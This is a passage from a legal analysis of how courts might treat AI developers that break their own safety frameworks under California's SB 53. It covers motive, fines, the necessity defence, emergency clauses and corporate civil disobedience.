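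The company might therefore have a better defense if its employee acted selflessly than if he acted out of ambition. If an engineer secretly switched off the filter only to help a friend's vaccine research, the company could argue that he wasn't acting for its benefit. That argument wouldn't affect the engineer's own guilt. It also wouldn't work in case 3, where the executives made the decision for the company and the launch also brought in sales.

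### An honest mistake about the law

Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, but it can be a defence to a crime that requires willfulness. The leading case concerns John Cheek, an airline pilot who stopped filing tax returns after attending meetings of a group that considered the income tax invalid. He said he believed wages weren't income. According to FindLaw's text of the decision, the trial judge told the jury that a misunderstanding of the law could help Cheek only if it was reasonable.

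In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant who sincerely misunderstands a tax duty doesn't willfully violate it, however unreasonable the misunderstanding. But Cheek had also argued that the tax laws were unconstitutional, and the Court held that this belief was no defence, because a person who has studied a law and concluded that it is invalid knows what it requires. Cheek got a new trial, and a second jury convicted him.

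*Cheek* doesn't help a developer that faces a penalty under SB 53, which applies whether or not the breach was willful. But if California made it a crime to willfully break a safety framework, and courts followed *Cheek*, the staff in case 2 would be not guilty, because they sincerely misread the word "deploy". Jurors would still have to believe them, and would find that harder the stranger the reading was. An email in which a company lawyer said that the promise covered customer trials could defeat the defence.

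The company in case 3 would be guilty, because it understood its promise and decided that people would die if it kept it. That is a disagreement with the rule, even if a humane one. The company would have a defence if it had sincerely believed that the law had an unwritten exception for epidemics, but it could hardly claim that after announcing that it was breaking its promise. If it thought SB 53 was unconstitutional, it could have asked a court to decide that before the launch.

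A careless company can therefore be in a better legal position than a conscientious one, because an offence of willfulness is meant to punish people who defy a rule they understand, as the company in case 3 did.

### Whether to charge or settle

Prosecutors don't have to charge everyone they could convict. The Department of Justice lists eleven factors that federal prosecutors should consider before charging a company, including the seriousness of the offence, the company's history, its cooperation and whether a civil case would be enough. Motive isn't on the list, but the Department calls the list illustrative, so a prosecutor may still consider motive.

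If the launch in case 3 were a federal crime, the company would do better to rely on the listed factors than on its good intentions. It disclosed the breach itself, and regulators could deal with it through civil penalties. Prosecutors must also consider how a prosecution would affect the public, so the company could point to the vaccine research that a prosecution might stop. Prosecutors would also weigh the danger of giving everyone an unfiltered model, which would count against the company. The principles create no enforceable rights, so the company couldn't cite them to challenge the prosecutors' decision, and they don't bind state prosecutors such as those in Florida.

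Motive may have more influence on the wording of a settlement. A federal settlement with a company should normally include an agreed account of the crime and the government's reasons for settling, and the Department publishes most of these agreements. A company would want the agreement to mention the epidemic. But to get that, it would have to sign an account of what its executives knew, which customers and investors could use in their own lawsuits. The settlement also wouldn't normally protect the executives from prosecution.

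### Civil penalties

A judge setting a penalty under California's Unfair Competition Law considers the seriousness, number, persistence and duration of the violations, as well as the defendant's willfulness and wealth. The statute doesn't mention motive, but its list isn't exhaustive. SB 53 lists only one factor, the severity of the violation. A company could argue that a breach meant to save lives is less severe. The Attorney General could answer that severity means the danger to the public, which doesn't depend on the company's motive.

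The Attorney General's reading seems better because the launch in case 3 gives customers the same unfiltered model as the launch in case 1. The company's openness helps it more than its motive does. It committed one likely violation of SB 53 instead of two, so the maximum penalty is $1 million instead of $2 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law, its deliberate decision might even count against it as willfulness.

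The EU AI Act doesn't tell the European Commission to consider motive either. The Commission could treat a three-week launch, with the filter restored when the epidemic ended, as less serious than a permanent one. But it could base that judgment on the launch's length and the steps the company took to limit the danger, without deciding whether the executives were sincere.

### A fine under the federal guidelines

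Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), federal judges calculate many corporate fines by taking a base fine, which measures the seriousness of the crime, and multiplying it by figures that depend on a culpability score. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the dollar amounts in the base fine table by between 18% and 50%, effective November 1, 2026.

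Suppose a court convicts the example company of wire fraud for its December 2026 lie in case 1. The lie earned the company $30 million in extra profit and cost its customers $8 million.

The base fine is the largest of three amounts:

- The table amount depends on the offence level. Wire fraud starts at level 7, a loss between $5 million and $15 million adds 18 levels, and having at least ten victims adds two. At level 27 the amount is $10 million. It was $8.5 million under the old table, which still applies to earlier offences.
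- The company's gain is $30 million.
- The loss that the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly is $8 million.

The base fine is therefore $30 million. Every company starts with a culpability score of five. The example company has 2,000 employees and its senior executives took part, which adds four points. A score of nine multiplies the base fine by 1.8 to 3.6, so the fine range is $54 million to $108 million.

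An effective compliance programme can reduce the company's score by three points. The company normally loses this reduction if senior executives took part in the crime, as they did here. It keeps the reduction only if its compliance staff report directly to the board, the programme discovered the fraud before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly reported the fraud, and nobody running the programme was involved.

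The company can also reduce its score by five points if it promptly reports itself before an investigation is imminent, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. If it cooperates and accepts responsibility only after an investigation begins, its score falls by two points. If it accepts responsibility but doesn't cooperate, its score falls by one.

The judge must then add any profit that the company hasn't paid back. If the company repays its customers' $8 million, the judge adds $22 million. Federal law would normally limit the total fine on a single count to twice the gain, or $60 million.

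| What the company does | Score | Range from the multipliers | Total fine, with the $22 million added and the $60 million limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies records to obstruct the investigation | 12 | $60 million to $120 million | $60 million |
| Denies everything and loses at trial | 9 | $54 million to $108 million | $60 million |
| Cooperates and accepts responsibility after investigators arrive | 7 | $42 million to $84 million | $60 million |
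| Reports itself promptly, cooperates and accepts responsibility | 4 | $24 million to $48 million | $46 million to $60 million |
| Does all this after a qualifying compliance programme finds the fraud | 1 | $6 million to $12 million | $28 million to $34 million |

These figures would be the same if the executives had lied to raise money for vaccine research. The largest reductions depend on what the company did after the fraud and whether it already had measures in place to detect fraud.

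A principled company might even find the reductions harder to get. It must report to the authorities, so a public announcement may not be enough. It must also accept responsibility for a crime, which is difficult for executives who insist they did the right thing. A company can sometimes go to trial to challenge the law itself and still get credit, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission describes this as rare.

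Judges have discretion over how to treat motive. Within the guideline range, they consider how serious the offence was and what punishment would be just. They can also go below the range, because the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). Until November 2025, the guidelines for individuals expressly suggested a lighter sentence for some people who broke the law to avoid a greater harm, and gave mercy killing as an example. The Commission deleted that passage along with most formal departures from the guidelines, but judges can still consider the same facts.

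The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that courts applied the fine guidelines in only 32.7% of the 110 corporate cases in its data for fiscal 2025. The guidelines don't cover some offences, such as environmental crimes. If Congress created a new AI offence and the Commission didn't add it to the list of covered offences, judges would set the fine under general sentencing law, which gives them more room to consider why the company acted.

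### Conscientious protesters in England

English courts have said much more about good motives, mainly in cases about protesters. In November 2022 the police arrested 45 supporters of Just Stop Oil, a climate campaign, who had climbed or tried to climb gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. A judge sentenced five people for conspiring to organise the protest, giving Roger Hallam five years in prison and the others four years each. They appealed, along with 11 people convicted over related protests, including two who had thrown soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*.

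The Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others* (2025) confirmed that a conscientious motive is relevant to the sentence in every such case, and that a judge would be wrong to ignore it. Judges should consider it mainly when assessing culpability, meaning how much the offender is to blame. But they can still find a conscientious offender highly culpable, and they don't have to say how much the motive reduced the sentence. Ni Chearnaigh (2026), in a commentary for a barristers' chambers, traces this approach to Lord Hoffmann's opinion in *R v Jones* (2006), a case about protests against the Iraq war.

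A good motive reduces a sentence less when the offender's conduct is more extreme. In an earlier case, *R v Trowland* (2023), two men had closed a major bridge on the M25, and the trial judge cut their sentences by 25% because of their motives. The Court of Appeal called this "arguably generous", because the men had set out to cause as much disruption as possible. It also distinguished persuading people from compelling them. In *Hallam*, the court cut the five conspirators' sentences to between 30 months and four years and reduced one climber's sentence, but dismissed the other appeals, according to Climate Case Chart's *R v Hallam and Others*.

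The general principle doesn't rule out the same leniency for a company, since English judges must consider the culpability of every offender. But no English court appears to have applied *Hallam* to a company, and several of the reasons for leniency fit companies badly. The protesters were expressing political views, which human rights law protects, whereas a developer that launches a model is mostly selling a product. Courts are also especially cautious about imprisoning peaceful protesters, a concern that doesn't apply to companies because they can't be imprisoned.

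The requirement of proportion is easier to apply to AI developers. In case 3, the company removed the filter for every customer to help vaccine researchers. It could have given an unfiltered version only to laboratories it had checked. Unless it had a good reason not to, an English judge would probably find that its conduct was far out of proportion to its motive.

An English judge wouldn't decide whether the company was right about the epidemic, because under *Trowland*, judges may not evaluate the merits of a protester's cause when passing sentence. Mitigation therefore differs from the necessity defence, in which the comparison of harms affects whether the defendant is guilty.

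### The argument for leniency

The case for giving a well-meaning company a lighter punishment rests on four claims:

1. A company can have motives.
2. A court can find out what they were.
3. A company with better motives deserves less blame.
4. A company that deserves less blame should receive less punishment.

A court could treat a company as having a motive if, for example, its board debated the epidemic and voted on that basis. One objection is that only people have reasons for acting, and directors' reasons may differ. One may vote for a launch to save lives, another to raise the share price and a third because the chief executive wants it. But the philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's decision-making procedures can give it reasons of its own, distinct from those of its members. The law already attributes knowledge and intent to companies, so it would be inconsistent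 to refuse on principle to attribute motives to them.

The most serious problem is proving the motive, because a company's motives are nearly always mixed. The filter reduces sales, so the company in case 3 would have a commercial reason to remove it even if nobody were ill. Even its directors may not know whether they would have made the same decision if it had lost the company money.

The company also writes most of the evidence of its own motives. Once directors know that a judge may reduce a fine for good intentions, their lawyers will make sure the board minutes record good intentions. A protester can fake sincerity too, but usually has no legal department preparing the record before the offence.

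Courts could test a company's stated motive by giving more weight to what it sacrificed than to what it wrote. Its explanation would be believable if it supplied the model to vaccine laboratories at cost, refused other new customers and restored the filter when the epidemic ended. A judge should not be persuaded by any memo if the company raised prices and signed up advertising agencies. Messages that staff sent before anyone expected legal trouble would also be better evidence than a polished board paper.

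The link between motive and blame is easier to defend. Most people would think worse of executives who risked a biological attack for money than of executives who risked it to stop an epidemic. But in both cases the strangers put at risk had no say. Conviction can also make an offender more dangerous. In *Trowland* the court accepted that the strength of the protesters' beliefs was relevant to whether they would offend again. Executives certain of their own good judgement might likewise break their company's next promise without guilt.

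Even if the company deserves less blame, its fine shouldn't necessarily be lower, because corporate fines are also meant to deter. The American guidelines use the company's gain as a possible base fine so that companies don't profit from crime. A discount for good motives would weaken that deterrent, and every defendant would ask for one. The best answer is to treat deterrence and blame separately. A judge could take away the whole profit whatever the motive, then reduce the additional punishment only if the company had proved that it acted at its own expense.

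### Two motives a developer might claim

A developer might say it broke its safety promise because it had to keep up with less careful rivals. It would argue that when a responsible company falls behind, it loses influence over how the technology develops, and everyone is less safe. The argument isn't absurd. Competition was part of the reason for both OpenAI's exception for dangerous releases by rivals and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

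A company's claim that it broke a safety commitment to keep up with rivals for the public good is weak mitigation, though. Keeping up with rivals is also how a company makes money, so a judge could hardly separate the public-spirited motive from the commercial one. Every developer could make the same claim by pointing to the others, and a promise that gives way under competition fails when it is most needed. SB 53 would also have let the company amend its framework and publish its reasons. Competition does little to excuse a company that instead kept the old promise on its website and secretly broke it.

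Warning the public is a better motive. Suppose a developer promised to keep its most alarming test results confidential but publishes them because it thinks the government is ignoring the danger. Like the protesters, it is trying to persuade people, and the disclosure may frighten away customers. A judge could reasonably treat it more leniently, provided it left out details that would help an attacker and first tried to warn officials privately.

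Even this motive can be mixed, since a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is. The judge should ask whether the developer was raising money or launching a product at the time. If the developer released the unfiltered model to prove that such models are dangerous, it would deserve little leniency, because it would have exposed the public to the danger it was warning about.

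## Breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm

The necessity defence covers people who break the law because obeying it would lead to something worse, such as a prisoner who escapes from a burning jail or a lost hiker who takes food from a cabin. The law treats their conduct as justified, so a defendant who establishes necessity isn't guilty. A good motive without necessity may still reduce the punishment.

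Necessity is mainly a defence to crimes, and SB 53 doesn't make it a crime for a developer to break its own safety framework. To see how the defence would apply, suppose California made knowing violations a crime.

### The conditions

The best-known definition is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962. The encyclopedia article *Justification* quotes its text. The Code justifies conduct that a person "believes to be necessary to avoid an evil to himself or another", provided that:

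- the evil avoided is greater than the one that the broken law aims to prevent;
- no other legal rule deals with the specific situation; and
- the legislature has not plainly chosen to exclude the justification.

People who were reckless or negligent in creating the situation or in judging the need to act lose the defence only for crimes that require no more than recklessness or negligence.

The Code has had less influence on this subject than its fame suggests. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that the federal government and most states have never enacted a general necessity defence, and that the states that did added significant restrictions. For example, the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* follows the Code closely but requires the harm avoided to be imminent. Delaware's version, reproduced in Pocket Law's *Justification*, covers only an "emergency measure" against an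 injury that is about to occur through no fault of the defendant, and requires the harm avoided to clearly outweigh the harm done.

Elsewhere, judges apply versions that courts developed without a statute. The strictest combination of the conditions would require a defendant to show that:

1. the harm was imminent;
2. there was no reasonable lawful alternative;
3. the defendant reasonably expected the act itself to prevent the harm;
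4. the act did less harm than it prevented;
5. the legislature had not already decided the question the other way; and
6. the defendant was not at fault in creating the danger.

The Ninth Circuit lists the first four requirements, which Schwartz, in the University of Chicago Law Review, calls typical of federal law. California's standard jury instructions also require that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency, and the defendant must prove the defence by a preponderance of the evidence. Under the Model Penal Code, the judge or jury decides which harm is worse, not the defendant, according to a criminal-law treatise on vLex.

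### Protesters in a tax office

In December 1989, thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the walls and chanted against American involvement in El Salvador. Officers arrested them after they ignored orders to leave. Three of them later argued that their protest was necessary to prevent more bloodshed there. The trial judge accepted that they acted only out of humanitarian concern but rejected their necessity defence.

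In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of protesters who had obstructed a tax office. It ruled that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break one law to change a different law or policy. The court reasoned that a lawful policy isn't a harm that courts can recognise, even if protesters hate it. Obstructing a tax office wouldn't stop the killing they were protesting against, because Congress would first have to change its mind. Protesters also always have the lawful alternative of petitioning Congress, even if they are unlikely to succeed. One of the three judges agreed with the result but thought that the court's earlier decisions didn't allow it to rule out the defence in every such case.

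The court described necessity as letting people act as "individual legislatures" and make a one-time exception that a real legislature would have made in the same circumstances. A useful test for any developer that claims the defence is therefore whether lawmakers would have written an exception for what it did.

### The cannabis cooperative

Sometimes lawmakers have already decided whether a rule may be broken to prevent a greater harm. California voters legalised medical marijuana in 1996, but federal law still prohibited it. The Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative, a nonprofit with a doctor as its medical director, supplied patients who had a physician's approval. The federal government obtained a court order to stop it. The cooperative openly disobeyed the order and argued that its patients had no other effective treatment.

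In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against the cooperative. According to FindLaw's text of the decision, a necessity defense can't succeed when the legislature has itself made a "determination of values". Congress had put marijuana in a category of drugs with no accepted medical use and allowed only one exception, for government-approved research, so the patients' suffering couldn't justify another.

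The majority also called it an "open question" whether federal courts can ever recognise a necessity defence that a statute doesn't provide. Three justices who agreed with the result objected to this remark. The Congressional Research Service notes that several federal appeals courts have recognised the defence.

The cooperative resembles the company in case 3, which also broke a rule openly to help sick people. But the company could better answer the claim that legislators had already settled the matter. In SB 53, legislators did not judge the value of any particular filter or review, because they let developers choose their own safeguards.

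### The English position

In 2003 protesters entered a British air base and a military port to hinder the invasion of Iraq. In *R v Jones* (2006), the House of Lords rejected their defence that they were preventing a crime, mainly because the crime they alleged, a war of aggression, doesn't exist in English domestic law. Lord Hoffmann, with whom three other judges agreed, added that courts shouldn't treat a protester like "the sheriff in a Western, the only law man in town". In a working democracy, people who believe that something is dangerous or illegal should normally turn to the police, the courts or Parliament.

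The Court of Appeal followed *Jones* in the case of the Stansted 15, activists who had blocked a deportation flight. Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty write in *Necessity, Non-Violent Direct Activism and the Stansted 15* that the court overturned the convictions on another ground but rejected the necessity defence because it saw the protest as a political act, not an attempt to save anyone from death or serious injury.

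### An urgent fix during an attack

Suppose hospitals use one of the example company's models to detect intruders in their networks. On a Friday night, criminals start using a technique that the model misses, and they shut down monitors in intensive care. By Saturday morning, the company has retrained the model to detect the technique. Its framework requires a five-day committee review before it deploys any retrained model. The company runs a few quick tests, sends the update to the affected hospitals that afternoon, and completes the review during the following week.

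The attack has already begun, so the harm is more than imminent. The causal link is also strong, because the update stops the intruders without anyone else having to change their mind. The criminals created the emergency, although a prosecutor could also blame the company if it had ignored earlier warnings about the technique.

The balance of harms probably favours the company. If the attack would kill two patients a day, ten would die during a five-day wait. The unreviewed update would need something like a 10% chance of killing 100 people to be equally dangerous, which seems unlikely for a narrow, partly tested change. The company's estimate would be more convincing if staff had written it down that morning.

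The company's defence is weakest on whether it had a lawful alternative. It could have asked the hospitals to disconnect their networks, but this might also have endangered patients. Under *Schoon*, only a reasonable alternative defeats the defence, and the court pointed out that nobody would expect a prisoner to wait in a burning cell for a possible rescue. A prosecutor's better argument is that the company could have amended its framework before sending the update. If the chief executive could have approved an emergency exception in ten minutes, the company had a lawful way to send it. Necessity would be a strong defence if the framework required a board vote that couldn't happen before Monday.

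The company would also need to return to its normal rules quickly. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the Supreme Court held that escaped prisoners can't claim necessity unless they tried to surrender once the danger had passed. By the same reasoning, the company couldn't use one weekend's attack to justify skipping reviews for the rest of the year.

Case 3 is weaker than the hospital example, because the company could have limited the unfiltered model to vaccine laboratories. That narrower launch would still have broken the promise, but it would have been much easier to justify.

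### A launch to stay ahead of a rival

Now suppose a rival with weaker safeguards plans to release a comparable model next month, while the example company's filter needs three more months of work. The executives believe the first company to launch will dominate the market and set the standard. They deploy their model this week without the filter.

The harm isn't imminent, even if the rival's launch is. The executives fear that a careless company will lead the industry and that this will eventually cause a disaster. The company also has lawful alternatives, such as giving officials its evidence about the rival, warning the public, releasing a weaker model that stays below the threshold, or openly amending its framework. Some of these might fail, but the company didn't try any of them.

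The causal link between the launch and preventing harm is even weaker. The launch doesn't remove the rival's model from the market, so next month there could be two badly protected models instead of one. The launch makes the world safer only if customers choose the company over its rival, the rival loses influence as a result, and the company uses its lead responsibly. Like the protesters in *Schoon*, the company is relying on decisions that other people haven't made yet.

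The company has also contributed to the danger, because launching early gives the rival a reason to hurry. The rival could make the same argument about the company. Having contributed to the danger would count heavily against the company in California. Under the Model Penal Code, the company could still raise the defence if the crime requires knowledge, but it would have to show that the launch was necessary and prevented a greater evil.

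The company's best reply is that imminence is only a rough test of whether this is the last chance to act, and that the Model Penal Code omits the imminence requirement for good reason. If the company had strong evidence that the rival's model would soon do most of the work of building its successors, so that nobody could ever catch up, this month might be the last chance to prevent a disaster several years away. The company could add that it didn't start the race, and that SB 53 gives officials no power to stop the rival's release.

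If the evidence were good enough, this would answer the objection about imminence and part of the objection about alternatives, but it wouldn't show that the launch would prevent the disaster. A legislature might also write an exception for emergency fixes, but not one for any developer with a less careful rival, since nearly every developer could claim it.

The company would have a better case, close to the hospital example, if criminals were already using the rival's model and the company gave its own unfiltered model only to the security teams fighting them.

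### Necessity and civil penalties

Even the company that helped the hospitals might have to pay a civil penalty. The Model Penal Code's defence applies to an "offense charged", meaning a crime, and SB 53 has no exception for emergencies. The company would have to persuade a court to read one into the statute.

Necessity does exist in civil law, mostly in disputes over property. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court denied damages to a man whose house was blown up on the orders of San Francisco's chief magistrate to stop a fire. But someone whose act was justified may still have to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted that a crew had been right to keep their ship tied to a dock during a storm, but still made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. English courts have become more sceptical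 of the defence. In *Jones*, Lord Hoffmann quoted an earlier judge's remark that anyone who pulled down a neighbour's house today to stop a fire "would be told that he ought to have dialled 999".

*Oakland Cannabis* was itself a civil suit for a court order. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may choose how to enforce a statute but may not choose to leave it unenforced. The ruling doesn't bind California courts applying a California statute, though they might find it persuasive.

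A court would therefore probably find that the company violated SB 53 in both examples. The penalties could differ greatly, since they depend on severity and the law sets no minimum. For the hospital update, the Attorney General might not sue, or a judge could impose a token sum. The company that launched to beat its rival could expect a penalty much closer to $1 million.

### Emergency clauses written in advance

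A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by including an emergency exception in its framework. If the framework allows the developer to postpone a review during a confirmed attack, postponing it isn't a breach, so the developer doesn't need a defence.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company has since begun to rewrite, contains several provisions of this kind. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, a "fast-track" provision lets the Safety Advisory Group speed up its review of a report, but not skip it. OpenAI's leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, so the group can't block an urgent release by delaying. The framework covers an update only if the update might plausibly reach a danger threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. OpenAI could probably release the hospital update without breaking these rules.

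OpenAI's exception for when a rival is less careful is closer to the second example, but it wouldn't cover that launch either. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so a prediction isn't enough. It must also share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger, which would be difficult for a company that had just launched without its main filter.

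In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. This is much closer to the legal conditions of necessity than a general fear of falling behind.

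Under SB 53, an emergency clause protects a developer only if it applies to the framework that the statute covers, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but an exception that appears only in that document might not excuse a breach of the newer one.

A clause that lets the company break its commitment in "exceptional circumstances" would excuse almost anything. A better clause would apply only after someone outside the product team confirmed that an attack was under way. It would limit the release to the people who needed it, keep certain safeguards in place throughout, and expire after a week unless the board renewed it. The company would also have to complete the missed review and publish an account of what it had done. Even a careful clause can't override a provider's duties under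 the EU AI Act.

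## Civil disobedience by companies

A company with no emergency clause and no necessity defence might break a rule it considers wrong, say so publicly and accept the consequences. Its executives would probably call this civil disobedience. American and English courts don't recognise principled disobedience as a defence in itself, though a conscientious offender may get a lighter sentence. The label still matters because it is the company's best argument that the public and the officials who decide whether to sue should not treat it as an ordinary lawbreaker. But the label is harder for a company to justify than for a person, and a company's directors face a legal risk that a protester doesn't.

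### What the term means

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the standard definition of civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act that breaks the law for a political purpose, usually to change a law or government policy. People who practise it act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system even while they break one of its rules. Rawls called this "fidelity to law". He thought civil disobedience was justified mainly against clear and serious injustice, and normally only after lawful appeals had failed.

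Several other kinds of lawbreaking resemble it.

| Kind of conduct | Open or secret | Aim | Attitude to the penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | Open | Change a law or policy | Accepts it | Black students sat at whites-only lunch counters in 1960 |
| Conscientious refusal | Usually open | Avoid taking part in a wrong | Often accepts it | A pacifist refuses military service |
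| Test case | Open | Get a court to rule on the law | Contests it in court | Homer Plessy sat in a whites-only railway carriage in 1892 |
| Covert evasion | Secret | Help someone or avoid a wrong | Tries to escape it | Families hid people who had escaped from slavery |
| Business strategy | Either | Make money | Treats it as a cost | Uber launched in cities without the licences officials said it needed |

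Civil disobedience in Rawls's sense differs from a test case because someone who practises it would go on opposing the law even if the courts upheld it. In Plessy's test case, his supporters arranged his arrest so that judges would decide whether segregated trains were constitutional, and the railway company cooperated because it disliked paying for extra carriages.

The hardest distinction to draw for companies is between civil disobedience and business strategy. Uber argued publicly that taxi rules were outdated, which sounds like a political cause. But it also used a program called Greyball to show city inspectors fake cars so they couldn't catch its drivers, and a company that hides from inspectors can't claim to respect the legal system.

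*Civil Disobedience in a Business Context* (Ostas 2010) defines civil disobedience more broadly than Rawls does, as any deliberate violation of the law for reasons of conscience and moral principle, including secret evasion. It applies this definition to the question of whether businesses must obey "inane" laws. Rawls's narrower definition works better for companies, because outsiders can't check whether a company that breaks the law in secret is acting from conscience, and secrecy is usually what makes corporate lawbreaking profitable.

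Under both definitions, civil disobedience requires breaking a law. A small developer that drops a promised filter breaks its word but not SB 53's duty to comply with a framework, so this isn't civil disobedience even if the company announces it publicly. Anthropic also wasn't disobeying anyone when it removed the pledge to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026. But under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework now also breaks the law.

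### Companies that break laws openly

Some corporate lawbreaking has improved the law. Pollman (2019) argues in *Corporate Disobedience* that legal scholars have overlooked its role in innovation and legal change. One of her examples is Kellogg, which began putting health claims about fibre on its cereal boxes in 1984, when regulations prohibited them. The National Cancer Institute supported the campaign. In 1990, Congress passed a law that allowed some health claims on food.

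When a company breaks the law, Pollman suggests asking whether it did so openly, whether it was seeking to change the law or only reacting to enforcement, and whether it operates for profit. These questions are a sensible guide for a prosecutor or regulator, but Pollman says they don't relieve anyone of liability, and she doesn't claim that a useful result excuses the violation.

The political scientist Charles Murray went much further in his 2015 book *By the People*. He urged companies to band together and violate regulations they consider "pointless, stupid or tyrannical". Agencies have too few inspectors to catch everyone, so he expected them to leave most violators alone. The companies would pay into defence funds to cover the legal fees of those who were caught.

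The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not ‘Civil Disobedience’* replies that people who practise civil disobedience accept punishment to show that a law is unjust, whereas Murray wanted companies to fight every penalty. It also compares his plan to arsonists running off in the night. The first objection is right. The arson comparison is less fair, since companies that set up a joint defence fund are hardly hiding, but Murray did rely on regulators not catching most violators, which is different from inviting arrest.

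A more practical objection is that companies would decide for themselves which laws were pointless. The Center for Progressive Reform cites a coal company that had received 324 safety citations at a Utah mine before a collapse in 2007 led to the deaths of six miners and three rescuers. The company's owner made clear he had little respect for most federal mining rules. An AI developer's judgement about which safety rules are pointless is open to the same doubt. A defence fund would also cost developers very little under SB 53, since if five companies shared a $1 million penalty, each would pay $200,000.

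### Whose conscience and whose penalty

Ripken (2024), in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, makes the main academic case for allowing companies to practise civil disobedience. In her view, its purpose is to expose an injustice, start a public debate and bring about reform, and a company can arguably do this as well as a person can. She doesn't think this requires proof that a company has a human-like soul or conscience. American law already protects corporate speech because it contributes to public debate, and she reasons that a company's open defiance of a law can contribute in a similar way.

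William Scheuerman, a political theorist who writes on civil disobedience, objects that this ignores how large companies work. He describes many of them as private governments, whose managers give orders to people who had no say in choosing them. When such a company announces that its conscience forbids it to obey a law, it means the conscience of a few executives. The employees who carry out the decision may disagree with it, and so may the shareholders, many of whom own their shares through a pension fund and don't know which companies they own. A protest movement can also have domineering leaders, but its members can usually leave without losing their income.

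Scheuerman's second argument is that letting large companies break laws would give them even more influence over people who have only a vote. Civil disobedience has traditionally been a way for people with little influence to get a hearing, but a large company can already hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and threaten to move its offices to another state. Ripken answers that powerful companies sometimes use their influence to help people who have none, and that governments listen to them. Both points are true, and they are a reason to want powerful allies, but they don't show that companies should be free to break the law.

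Both writers discuss the owners of two Atlanta hotels and a restaurant elsewhere in Georgia who defied segregation during the civil rights era. Segregationists picketed and boycotted their businesses, and the owners lost money. Scheuerman accepts that small businesses like these might practise civil disobedience, because the owners make the decision themselves and suffer for it. He would also allow large companies more room to disobey if a democracy were turning into an authoritarian state, where he thinks resistance matters more than perfect motives. But the company would then have to decide when democracy had decayed far enough, and it would have an obvious interest in the answer.

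The example company would struggle to show that it had really accepted a penalty. It could easily afford a $1 million penalty under SB 53, and the executives who made the decision would pay none of it. Ripken points out that companies can also lose customers, licences and their reputation, and in extreme cases a court can dissolve them. Accepting those losses would show more commitment than paying the fine, but they fall largely on employees and shareholders who didn't choose to protest. The executives could make a more convincing sacrifice by giving up their bonuses.

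The remaining problem is that companies rarely break a law when doing so is certain to lose them money. Ripken relies on openness to keep self-interest in check, but a company that is open about a violation can still profit from it, as Uber did. A better test is whether the company gave up the income from its lawbreaking. A developer that released a model in breach of its framework could supply it at cost or donate the revenue. If it did neither, it would be asking the public to trust its account of its motives just after it had broken its safety commitments.

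### Why directors are exposed

Directors who openly break the law on principle may be personally liable for it. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets people form a corporation only for lawful business.

Delaware courts normally don't second-guess directors' decisions, even bad ones, if the directors acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Directors lose that protection if they knowingly cause the company to break the law, because the courts treat this as disloyalty to the company. The best-known statement of the rule comes from a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company that owned a West Virginia mine where an explosion had killed 29 people. The judge wrote that directors are disloyal if they knowingly make a company "seek profit by violating the law."

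Directors who break the law for a good cause probably couldn't defend themselves by saying they weren't seeking profit. In a 2006 case about Disney, Delaware's Supreme Court described acting "with the intent to violate applicable positive law" as an example of bad faith, and it didn't limit this to violations for money.

*Rogue Corporations* (Pace, 2020) explains how severe the consequences can be for directors. A Delaware company's charter can protect them from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for knowing violations of the law. The company can't reimburse them afterwards either, because reimbursement requires good faith. Shareholders might win without proving that the company lost money, and a judge could at least make the directors pay the shareholders' legal fees.

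Suppose the company in case 3 pays a $1 million penalty under SB 53 and owes the drug company $400,000 for its replacement filter. Shareholders could sue the directors on the company's behalf to recover the $1.4 million. Rawls requires civil disobedience to be public, but the directors' announcement that they had decided to break the law would be the best evidence against them, because it would prove they did so knowingly. They could only argue that they knew they were breaking a promise but didn't know that a statute required them to keep it, which would be hard to believe of a large developer's board.

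The rule's scope is somewhat uncertain. "Positive law" usually means statutes and regulations, so directors who break a purely voluntary safety promise keep their normal protection. Pace also asks whether a Delaware director has to obey the laws of other states and countries. Directors probably do have to obey California's laws, because *Massey* concerned mine-safety rules that Delaware hadn't written. If so, SB 53 may have changed directors' position more than the company's. Before 2026, breaking a framework was a business decision that courts would rarely question, but now it can count as disloyalty.

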